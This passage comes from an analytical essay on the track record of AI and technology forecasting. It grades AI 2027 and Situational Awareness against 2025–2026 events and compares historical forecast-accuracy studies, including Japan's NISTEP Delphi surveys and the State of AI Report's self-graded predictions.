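AI Futures Project's *AI 2027: Media, Reactions, Criticism* (2025) gives a reason for that gap, using an example in which a market crash, a war over Taiwan and public unrest each have a 30% chance of happening. Each is unlikely, so none appears in the story. But if the three are independent, the chance of at least one is 1 − 0.7³, or about 66%. A story made up of the most likely event at each step will therefore tend to leave out disruptions, many of them political.

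In February 2026, Lifland and Kokotajlo, who co-wrote the AI 2027 scenario, checked its predictions for 2025 in *Grading AI 2027’s 2025 Predictions* (Lifland and Kokotajlo, 2026). They gave each measurable prediction a multiplier, where 1 means that progress matched the scenario's pace and 0.5 means that it was half as fast. Their combined figures ranged from 58% to 66% of the predicted pace. They had expected the top score on SWE-bench Verified to rise from 72% to 85% by mid-2025, but the best model scored 74.5%. OpenAI's revenue was about $20 billion, slightly above the forecast of $18 billion.

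The AI Futures Project averaged the results by category. Averaging the 15 individual predictions gives a higher figure, 75%, because seven of them concerned computing power, which grew mostly as planned. The group preferred the lower figure because it thinks computing power is a weaker indicator of the models' abilities.

The original scenario also contained an error in its graph of one of the measures. METR, an organisation that tests AI models, measures the length of coding task that a model can complete 80% of the time, based on how long a person would need. Progress on this measure was 1.04 times as fast as the group's model implied, but only 0.66 times as fast as the published graph showed.

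A critic quoted in the newsletter Second Thoughts argued that even 65% was too generous, because benchmarks and data centres had raised the average. Progress on the scenario's central mechanism, AI speeding up AI research, was only 17% of what the scenario predicted. The criticism was fair in early 2026, since a forecast of runaway research depends far more on that speed-up than on the number of data centres.

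By the start of 2026, Kokotajlo's median date for an "automated coder", an AI that a leading company would rather keep than its human programmers, had moved back to late 2029. In *Q1 2026 Timelines Update*, Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead (2026) reported that it was mid-2028 by April, partly because coding agents had improved faster than they expected. By August, Kokotajlo's median was November 2027 and Lifland's was January 2030.

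*Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) also gives a simple way to calculate when an automated coder will arrive. Let *u* be how many times faster programmers work with AI, so that *u* − 1 is the gain. Kokotajlo estimated that *u* was 2 in August 2026, that the gain doubled every five months, and that an automated coder would need a *u* of 20. The gain must then rise from 1 to 19, which takes about 4.2 doublings, or 21 months, and gives May 2028. If *u* was 1.2 instead, the gain must rise from 0.2 to 19, which gives about May 2029. Estimates of *u* vary at least that much. A METR study found between 1.04 and 1.2, which METR thought was too low, while Anthropic's staff estimated about 4 for themselves.

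The same August update estimated that actual progress was running at 70% to 90% of the scenario's pace. Then METR estimated that Anthropic was making AI progress at about twice its historical rate, and guessed that AI caused about 80% of the acceleration. From this, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) calculated in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that AI was speeding up progress 1.7-fold, five months earlier than in *AI 2027*. Less than three months before, under even their most aggressive model, such a speed-up had less than a 4% chance of happening by November.

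All the forecasts in the update now say that a "superhuman AI researcher", an AI that a company would prefer to a team of the world's best human researchers, will probably arrive in 2027. They also give a 35% to 65% chance that AI will be better than top experts at virtually every task before 2028. The revision relies heavily on METR's figure for one company, and METR said that anything from 1.3 to 3 times the historical rate would not surprise it. Several simple extrapolations also point to 2027, but one based on employees' own reports of how much AI helps them points to mid-2028.

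The November forecast is conditional on "no substantial deliberate slowdown". The August forecasts similarly assumed that companies would go as fast as the technology allowed. These are technical forecasts that leave out institutions. The forecasters also want a slowdown, and call for an industry-wide pause followed by an international agreement. An alarming date helps that campaign. But in 2025 they moved their dates later, even though this weakened their case, which is some evidence that they follow the data.

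### How *AI 2027* has fared on governments and the public

According to Astral Codex Ten, whose author co-wrote the scenario, the US government "wakes up" to AI in early 2027 and brings AI companies into a relationship like the one it has with defence contractors. China does so at about the same time, and both governments push on despite public objections. The table compares some of the scenario's claims about institutions with actual events.

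| Claim | Date in the scenario | What has happened |
|---|---|---|
| The Pentagon contracts directly with the leading AI company | Early 2026 | Anthropic signed a $200 million contract in July 2025 |
| People sympathetic to AI safety lose their influence | May 2027 | In February 2026 the Pentagon labelled Anthropic a "supply chain risk"; a judge blocked this |
| The leading company keeps its best model from the public | January 2027 | In April 2026 Anthropic limited Claude Mythos Preview to about 40 organisations |
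| China merges its AI laboratories and computing power | Mid-2026 | Its companies still compete independently |

The American entries come from the *AI 2027 Update* (2026) by FutureSearch, a forecasting company that had worked on the scenario's timeline forecast. FutureSearch had predicted slower progress than the scenario did, so it had no obvious reason to overstate the scenario's accuracy. It moved its own median date for superhuman coders only from 2032 to 2031.

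These parallels are loose. In the scenario, the government grows close to the leading company and individual safety sympathisers lose their posts. In reality, the government tried to shut out an entire company, Anthropic, because it refused some of the Pentagon's terms, which OpenAI accepted. The scenario correctly predicted that the Pentagon would become involved, which happened early, and that safety would become a political issue, but it was less accurate about the form these developments took. Max Harms, an early critic, had warned that the scenario portrayed the Trump administration's AI policy as too sane and predictable.

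The writers expected a stronger response from China than has occurred. Nardo (2026) notes in *Forecasting alpha is running out* that DeepSeek, Moonshot and Z.ai still compete independently. Nardo concludes more generally that forecasters have done well on technology by trusting straight lines on logarithmic graphs, and badly on politics and culture, where no such lines exist.

*AI 2027 Tracker* (2026), posted on the forum LessWrong in April, suggests the reverse. It tracks 53 of the scenario's predictions and counts 14 as confirmed, 3 as ahead of schedule, 10 as on track, 4 as behind schedule, 13 as still emerging and 9 as not yet testable. That puts 27 of 53 (51%) on schedule or better, or 27 of 31 (87%) if the emerging and untestable predictions are left out. It concludes that most capability predictions are running late, while those about safety, security and governance are coming true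 early.

The two conclusions conflict partly because Nardo and the tracker classify claims differently. The tracker's main example of a risk that arrived early is that Mythos found thousands of unknown software flaws by itself, about a year before the scenario's Agent-2 model was due to do so. Finding flaws is a capability, so this was a technical claim that came true sooner than forecast. The one-year lead is disputable, because the scenario also describes a model as a good hacker in late 2025, and by that passage Mythos was a few months late. The relationship between the Pentagon and the AI companies is institutional, and the tracker and FutureSearch agree that events there came early. Nardo's example of China is also institutional, but it suggests the opposite.

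The tracker's author uses AI agents to gather evidence and personally approves each change of status. One of the author's stated aims is to create urgency about safety, which could bias close calls towards "on track".

The AI Futures Project stood by a forecast that only 4% of Americans would name AI as the country's most important problem in 2027. Philip, who hosts the YouTube channel AI Explained, thought this underestimated public anger about AI that can hack, whereas Harms thought the public would not take AI seriously even in 2027. In Gallup's *Most Important Problem*, the share naming computers or technology never rose above 1% between March and September 2026. The forecast isn't due yet, but that share would have to grow several-fold to reach 4%. The poll is a narrow measure of opinion, as people can worry about AI and still think that inflation matters more. Gallup (2026) found that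 27% of Americans trust businesses to use AI responsibly, down from 31% in 2025.

### *Situational Awareness*

In June 2024 Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, published *Situational Awareness*, a 165-page essay predicting AGI by 2027 and an arms race with China. He runs an investment firm focused on AGI, so he gains if investors share his view of how fast AI will advance.

The essay's main technical argument uses a trend in "effective compute", which combines computing power with the efficiency of the methods that use it. Aschenbrenner expected each to grow about 3.2-fold a year, so effective compute would grow about tenfold a year. This is close to later measurements and far above the growth in Cotra's 2020 model.

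He expected the models of leading American companies to pull ahead of those that anyone can download, because the companies would keep their best methods secret. He also expected the US government to start its own AGI project, which he called "The Project", by 2027 or 2028. The table compares the verdicts in *How did Leo do* (2026) and its readers' comments with the position in December.

| Claim | Type | Verdict in spring or summer 2026 | December 2026 |
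|---|---|---|---|
| Steady growth in capability and effective compute | Technical | On track | On track, and ahead in mathematics |
| $100 billion in annual AI revenue by mid-2026 | Adoption | Behind, at $60 billion at most | Reached in July if OpenAI and Anthropic count together |
| AGI by 2027 | Technical | Open | Open, with a year left |
| Open models fade | Technical and institutional | Wrong | Wrong, though some dispute it |
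| A US government AGI project by 2027 or 2028 | Institutional | Open | Open, with no such project yet |

Aschenbrenner's revenue forecast was his clearest miss in March, but by July the gap had nearly closed. It would still count as a miss if one company had to earn the whole amount, since Todd puts Anthropic's revenue at around $65 billion in September.

Aschenbrenner's forecast that open models would "fade" holds in the narrow sense that the strongest models still come from companies that keep them private. But by mid-2026 the best Chinese open models were only about three to six months behind. His error was partly technical, because he underestimated how cheaply others could catch up, including by training on a stronger model's answers. It was also institutional, because he didn't expect Chinese companies to keep giving away such good models. This matters for his wider argument because,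 if rivals can download a nearly equal model within months, locking up an American one only delays them.

Aschenbrenner's forecast of an arms race is also in doubt. One reader of *How did Leo do* noted that the Chinese government had discouraged or delayed imports of Nvidia's H200 chips, prioritising its own chip industry over a quick race to AGI. The reader also thought Chinese companies had become much more competitive since 2024, which counts somewhat in Aschenbrenner's favour. Like *AI 2027*, his forecast seems to have overestimated how far Beijing would treat AI as an emergency.

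Anthropic's Claude did most of the grading in *How did Leo do*, using prompts written by the person who published it, and Google's Gemini criticised the drafts. The first version gave too little weight to competition between the US and China, which is central to the essay being graded, and a new section was added only after a reader objected. The rest of the grading is easier because forecasts such as revenue figures can be checked against one number, whereas people can disagree about what counts as "an arms race".

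### Why the usual technical error reversed

Simon and Minsky had no measured trend to extend, so they guessed when researchers would have the missing ideas, and their guesses were too early. From about 2012, forecasters had trends in computing power and test scores to extend, and those who extended them did well. Others distrusted the trends, in part because so many AI predictions had failed before, and predicted progress too late. Todd's habit of choosing forecasts between the old trend and the new one is a mild form of this caution.

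Forecasting questions have also changed. Early forecasters predicted machines that could do anything a person can, while recent surveys include questions about mathematics and coding tests. Computers can check the answers to these tests, and developers can train models directly on similar problems. Progress in the physical world has been slower. The researchers of 2016 were too optimistic about robotics, as carmakers were about driverless cars. The reversal from too much optimism to too little is therefore clearest for language, code and mathematics.

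Forecasters who expected too much used to say that they were "right about the technology" and blamed regulators or customers. Some who expected too little were wrong about the technology but right about its effects. For example, a superforecaster who expected modest test scores and no visible change in GDP by 2026 was wrong about the scores and right about GDP. The correct GDP forecast may hide an error about adoption, because the same person might well have predicted a large economic effect if they had known how high the scores would be. Nobody asked what they would have predicted in that case, so a coder can't tell whether the forecaster understood how slowly firms change or made two errors that cancelled out.

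Any judgement of *AI 2027*'s accuracy needs a date. A self-assessment in February 2026 found that the scenario had been too optimistic about the technology, but by November one important measure was five months ahead of it. *AI 2027* has superhuman coders working at the leading company in March 2027, 23 months after publication. With a tolerance of 20% of that time, the claim would be wrong if they had not arrived by about August 2027. If governments or companies halt development before then, the November forecast will remain untested, because it assumes no such halt. The 2025 scenario includes no pause before that point, so a halt would have to be classified as an institutional error.

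## Counting errors across many forecasts

People graded *AI 2027* and *Situational Awareness* because they were famous, and famous forecasts are seldom typical. Some researchers have instead scored every forecast in a book, a series of surveys or an annual report. Most of these forecasts are about technology in general, so they provide less evidence about AI, but there are far more of them.

### Forecasts of technology and forecasts of its effects

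*The accuracy of technological forecasts, 1890–1940* (Wise, 1976) is one of the oldest studies of forecasting errors, and it comes closest to testing whether forecasters predict technology more accurately than its effects on people. It compared predictions that Americans made in those years with what happened. Fewer than half had come true or were on their way to doing so. Predictions about the effects of a technology were significantly less accurate than predictions about the technology itself.

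Forecasts of a technology's effects depend on more uncertain steps than forecasts of the technology itself, so they would be less accurate even if forecasters understood people as well as machines. Someone who is right 70% of the time at each of two independent steps gets both right only 49% of the time. An effect can also fail to appear because a law forbids the product or because few people want to buy it, so Wise's comparison does not separate institutional errors from adoption errors.

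Wise found that general technical expertise helped forecasters only slightly, if at all, and that expertise in the particular subject did not help. Predictions that things would stay the same were about as accurate as predictions of change.

In *What can past technology forecasts tell us about the future?*, Albright (2002) examined 100 innovations that Herman Kahn and Anthony Wiener had called "very likely" in their 1967 book *The Year 2000*. Eight judges with backgrounds in industry and universities rated each forecast from 1 (a remarkable success) to 5 (absurd). About 45% of the forecasts had an average rating of 2 or lower, which counted as accurate. About 80% of the forecasts about computers and communication were accurate, while no other field did better than about 50%.

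Albright's explanation is that the cost of computing and communication was already falling steadily in 1967 and their performance was rising, so forecasters had a trend to extend. The four best-rated forecasts included cheap worldwide communication and the widespread use of computers in business. The four worst included two about human hibernation and one about using nuclear explosives for mining and excavation.

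A simple accuracy score gives the nuclear and hibernation forecasts the same bad rating without recording why each failed. American engineers had already dug a huge crater in Nevada with a nuclear device in 1962, so fallout and political opposition probably did more to stop nuclear excavation than the physics did. Hibernation failed because nobody knew how to do it.

According to Muehlhauser (2016), in *Evaluation of some technology forecasts from “The Year 2000”*, the 45% is hard to interpret because nobody asked other experts in 1967 how likely the same 100 innovations were. The judges also disagreed most about vaguely worded forecasts, such as one about new techniques for keeping fit. But Kahn and Wiener seem to have been badly overconfident, since they wrote that they would probably agree with 90% to 95% of the estimates. Muehlhauser rejected a weaker reading of this claim because they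 gave odds as high as five to one in favour, or 83%, to innovations on a separate "less likely" list. They must therefore have thought the innovations on the main list were likelier than that.

*Long-term forecasts of military technologies for a 20–30 year horizon* (Kott and Perconti, 2018) assessed forecasts from the 1990s about the weapons and equipment that would appear by 2020. Expert assessors gave the forecasts an average accuracy of 0.76. Here too, forecasts about gathering and processing information were significantly more accurate than forecasts about technologies with physical effects, such as guns and missiles. By a more lenient measure, 89% of the forecasts had named a direction of research that had either produced results or still looked promising twenty years later.

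These scores can't be compared with Albright's 45%, because they are averages that give credit for partial success, while his figure counts only forecasts that met a pass mark. Military forecasts probably also offer fewer chances for institutional error, since armed forces buy equipment for their own use and need fewer outside permissions than a taxi company or a hospital does.

### Why Japanese forecasts did not come true

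Japan has the best records of why forecasts failed. Since 1971 it has surveyed experts about every five years on what science and technology will achieve over the next thirty years. Its National Institute of Science and Technology Policy (NISTEP) now runs the surveys and checks how earlier forecasts turned out. The surveys use the Delphi method, in which experts answer the same questions at least twice and see a summary of everyone's first answers before they answer again.

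Yokoo (2011), in *Have Past Foresight exercises been able to correctly indicate future directions?*, reviewed the first five surveys, which together contained 4,320 topics. Each topic is a short description of a development, such as an HIV vaccine, and its predicted date is the experts' median answer. In NISTEP's 2009 survey round, twelve panels judged whether each topic had come true fully, partly or not at all. About 70% had come true at least partly, but not necessarily on time. The panels did not compare the predicted and actual years, because the actual year was often hard to establish.

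"Partly" accounts for most of the 70%. 未来工学研究所's *科学技術予測調査の実現率に関する調査*, by a Japanese research institute, gives the results about twenty years after each survey.

| Survey | Checked in | Came true | Partly came true | Did not come true |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1971 | 1989 | 28% | 36% | 36% |
| 1977 | 1994 | 21% | 63% | 16% |
| 1982 | 1999 | 20% | 51% | 29% |
| 1987 | 2004 | 16% | 55% | 29% |
| 1992 | 2009 | 10% | 58% | 32% |

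The institute suggests that one reason is that, from the third survey on, more topics were about a technology coming into wide use. Wide use depends on society as well as engineering and is hard to judge, so panels often chose "partly" for these topics. Their share rose from 19% of topics in the first survey to 27% in the fifth.

For each topic that had not come true, the panels chose from five reasons, which roughly match the three types of error. The table shows which type each reason matches and where each reason was common.

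| NISTEP's reason | Type of error | Where it was common |
|---|---|---|
| Technical problems | Technical | Most frequent overall; given for more than 75% of failed health and medical topics in all five surveys |
| Social problems | Mostly institutional | The first two surveys |
| Cost | Adoption | Energy, transport, construction, space and the oceans, where it sometimes came first |
| Too little need | Adoption | The first two surveys, and topics that experts had rated as less important |
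| Replaced by another technology | Technical, about form | Communications, where it explained about 30% of failures in the 1987 and 1992 surveys |

The panels blamed technical problems more often with each successive survey. Yokoo notes that many topics in the first two surveys had a social side. So the share of failures blamed on technical problems depended on which topics the organisers chose, as well as on how well the experts understood engineers and governments.

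Yokoo also lists 13 topics that the experts had rated among the 100 most important in 1992 and had expected by 2009, but that had not come true. The panels blamed technical problems alone for seven, including the HIV vaccine, and social problems alone for two, including the disposal of high-level nuclear waste. They attributed one each to cost, lack of need and replacement by another technology, and the last, a higher survival rate for cancer, to several causes.

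NISTEP's method probably undercounts institutional and adoption errors. The panels had to give a reason only for topics that had not come true at all. If a technology worked but a law or its price kept it from spreading as widely as the experts had forecast, the panel could call the topic "partly realised" and record no reason. More than half the topics in the last four surveys received that rating after twenty years.

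The method also gives no reason when something happens sooner than forecast. *過去の予測調査に挙げられた科学技術は実現したのか* (横尾 2010), an earlier Japanese version of Yokoo's article, counts these cases. Of the topics that experts had expected after the date of the check, 20% to 30% had already come true at least partly. The errors were largest in the life sciences, where experts in 1992 put 46 topics in 2010 or later and 29 of them had at least partly come true by the end of 2009. Energy and space, where experts also expected long waits, had only one or two topics each that came true early. In a survey completed just before scientists announced the cloning of Dolly the sheep in February 1997, the experts' median date for cloning livestock from body cells was 2015.

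In a newer check for NISTEP, 未来工学研究所 examined 1,596 topics from the fifth, sixth and seventh surveys, the last of which dates from 2001 (*未来科学技術の実現状況調査*, 2023). It used press releases and news articles, then expert questionnaires, then panels. Again, about 70% of the topics had come true at least partly. The institute kept the same five reasons for failure and added "other", but its summary does not give the share of failures for each reason.

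Little of this evidence is about AI. *生成AIや人工知能に関するデルファイ調査検索による科学技術予測の推移* (岸本 and 富澤, 2025), a keyword search by NISTEP researchers, found only 42 topics that mentioned AI in the surveys published between 1987 and 2001, compared with 44 in the 2025 survey alone. The early ones included a workstation that would do a secretary's job and a chip that would understand emotions. A keyword search misses topics that describe an intelligent machine in other words, but even so, the Japanese results are mainly evidence about medicine, energy, materials and other technologies.

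### An annual report that grades its own forecasts

The *State of AI Report*, a yearly review of the field, ends each edition with about ten AI forecasts for the next twelve months and grades them in the next edition. State of AI Report (2026) counts 69 graded forecasts since 2018, of which 33 were right, 13 partly right and 23 wrong. The success rate is 48% if only fully right forecasts count, and 57% if partly right ones earn half a point.

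Its writers conclude that they predicted "what the technology and its builders would do" better than the actions of dealmakers and governments. They base this on the 59 forecasts from the 2018 to 2024 editions, sorted by topic. Pooling research with hardware, and policy with geopolitics, gives nearly equal scores of 56% and 55%. But the topic labels don't reliably show what a forecast claims. The eight hardware forecasts concern takeovers, market values, Nvidia's position and the trade war, and none is about what a chip would be able to do. One successful hardware forecast was that Nvidia would not complete its purchase of the chip designer Arm, a deal that regulators were investigating. The only full success under geopolitics was a forecast that a Chinese laboratory would make a research breakthrough.

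The table shows how the scores change with the grouping, giving half a point for each partly right forecast.

| Group | Forecasts | Points | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Research and hardware | 24 | 13.5 | 56% |
| Policy and geopolitics | 10 | 5.5 | 55% |
| Research and industry ("technology and its builders") | 26 | 17.5 | 67% |
| Investment and geopolitics | 8 | 3 | 38% |
| Research, plus the Chinese breakthrough | 17 | 11 | 65% |
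| Policy, hardware, investment and the rest of geopolitics | 21 | 9.5 | 45% |

The last two rows follow the content of the forecasts most closely, and they support the writers' conclusion. But a difference of 20 percentage points between groups of 17 and 21 forecasts could easily be chance, since its margin of error is about 30 points either way. The samples for single topics are tiny. Geopolitics scored 1.5 out of 4, and one more success would have raised it to 63%, the same as research. Adding the 2025 forecasts, which were graded this year, changes little. Research and hardware then score 58%, and policy and geopolitics score 54%.

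State of AI Report's writers grade their own forecasts and publish a reason for every verdict, so readers can check them. Some verdicts look generous. *AI predictions for 2027* (2026) counts as a success the forecast that small models would match the best accuracy on ImageNet, an image recognition test, although the small model scored 89.53% and the record was 90.88%. The writers also say they never edit a forecast after publishing it. But one forecast was that an AI company would acquire a chip company, and their scorecard notes that the 2024 edition broadened this to "acquires or builds" and then counted it as a success.

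The one-year deadline particularly affects forecasts about governments, because a government can take years to do what a forecaster rightly expects, and the forecast is then marked wrong. In 2018 the writers predicted that access to Taiwanese and South Korean chipmakers would become an explicit part of the trade war between the US and China. They marked this wrong in 2019, but by 2022 chips were at the centre of American export controls. The forecast was about three years too early and Kokotajlo's date for the same controls was about two years too late, but both had the direction right.

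A short deadline can also make technical forecasting look easier, because someone who looks only a year ahead can often extend a trend or hear what laboratories are about to publish. In 2019, the State of AI Report correctly forecast that no self-driving company would drive more than 15 million miles; Waymo drove 1.45 million. A forecast for 2030 made on the same day would have been much harder.

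### Twelve forecasts, counted in several ways

Of these studies, only the Japanese reviews recorded why forecasts failed. Rewriting AI forecasts as separate claims and testing each claim can also show why they failed, though only for a small number of forecasts. The next table gives the results for twelve well-known ones. Its third column lists each error that would have been enough on its own to make the forecast fail.

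| Forecast | Binding condition | Errors that were each enough | Settled? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simon, 1960: machines can do any work by 1980 | Capability | Technical | Yes |
| Google and Urmson, 2012–14: self-driving cars on sale before 2017 and everywhere by 2019 | Adoption | Technical, institutional, adoption | Yes |
| Ford, 2017: level 4 taxis in production in 2021 | Capability | Technical | Yes |
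| Tesla, 2019: robotaxis in 2020 | Capability | Technical | Yes |
| Brooks, 2018: no general driverless taxi service before 2032 | Capability | Technical | Yes, if remote help is allowed |
| Hinton, 2016: no need to train more radiologists | Adoption | Technical, institutional, adoption | Yes |
| Frey and Osborne, 2013: 47% of US jobs at high risk | Capability | Technical | No, its period runs to 2033 |
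| Yudkowsky, 2011: a small team builds a self-improving AI unnoticed | Capability | Technical | No, it has no date |
| Barnett, 2023: sensible US rules against AI deception before 2035 | Government action | Institutional, if it fails | No |
| AI researchers, 2016: dates for 32 tasks | Capability | Technical | Yes |
| Todd, 2025: 32% on FrontierMath by the end of 2026 | Capability | Technical | Yes |
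| Aschenbrenner, 2024: a US government AGI project by 2027 or 2028 | Government action | Institutional, if it fails | No |

Google and Urmson share a row because Urmson led Google's project. Google's forecast, taken alone, would have capability as its binding condition. Yudkowsky's row lists only a technical error because his institutional error mostly followed from it. Barnett's and Aschenbrenner's forecasts may still come true, so any count that includes them as errors is provisional.

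| Way of counting | Forecasts | Technical | Institutional | Adoption |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Binding condition only | 12 | 8 | 2 | 2 |
| Every error that was enough (counterfactual test) | 12 | 10 | 4 | 2 |
| Binding condition, settled forecasts only | 8 | 6 | 0 | 2 |
| Counterfactual test, settled forecasts only | 8 | 8 | 2 | 2 |
| Counterfactual test, without forecasts that are only about capability | 8 | 6 | 4 | 2 |

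Technical errors are the largest category in every row, making up between half and three quarters of all errors. The institutional share varies more, from zero to a third.

Labeling each forecast only by its binding condition undercounts institutional errors, because each forecast gets just one label. Hinton's forecast about radiologists is labeled an adoption error, since hospitals still need as many radiologists as ever. But even if hospitals had needed fewer, radiologists would have kept their jobs because insurers refuse to cover software that works without a doctor. The counterfactual test counts this institutional error as well.

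Removing the unsettled forecasts also removes both forecasts purely about governments, which have deadlines of 2028 and the end of 2034. Forecasts about test scores tend to have short deadlines, so a coder who counts only settled forecasts will usually have more technical ones. In this sample the rule also removes two technical errors, from Frey and Osborne and from Yudkowsky, but the institutional count starts smaller and drops to zero when the binding condition is applied too.

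The last row leaves out Simon, Todd, the 2016 survey, and Frey and Osborne, because their forecasts were only about what machines could do and so made no institutional assumption that could be wrong. Without them, technical errors outnumber institutional errors six to four.

From there, institutional errors can outnumber technical ones only if the coder makes three more choices that all favor that result. Treating Yudkowsky's low opinion of governments as a separate error makes the count six technical errors to five institutional ones. Using the strict meaning of "driverless", under which Brooks has not been wrong so far, makes it five each. If Ford's project failed because the company ran out of patience and money, its error moves to adoption, and institutional errors lead five to four. A reasonable coder could defend any one of these choices, but two of the five institutional errors would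 still be forecasts whose deadlines have not passed.

The counts also depend on what gets its own row. The 2016 survey covered 32 tasks but has one row, the same as Ford's single promise. If every task had a row, technical errors would far outnumber all others. The survey could also be left out as a success, since the researchers were about right overall, which would remove one technical error from each of the first four rows.

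The twelve forecasts are famous ones, not a random sample. Four are about driverless cars, and none is a modest forecast that came true. If forecasts about courts and licensing boards had attracted as much attention as promises about robotaxis, the list would probably include more institutional errors. Estimating the share of technical errors to within ten percentage points would require a random sample of about 100 failed forecasts.
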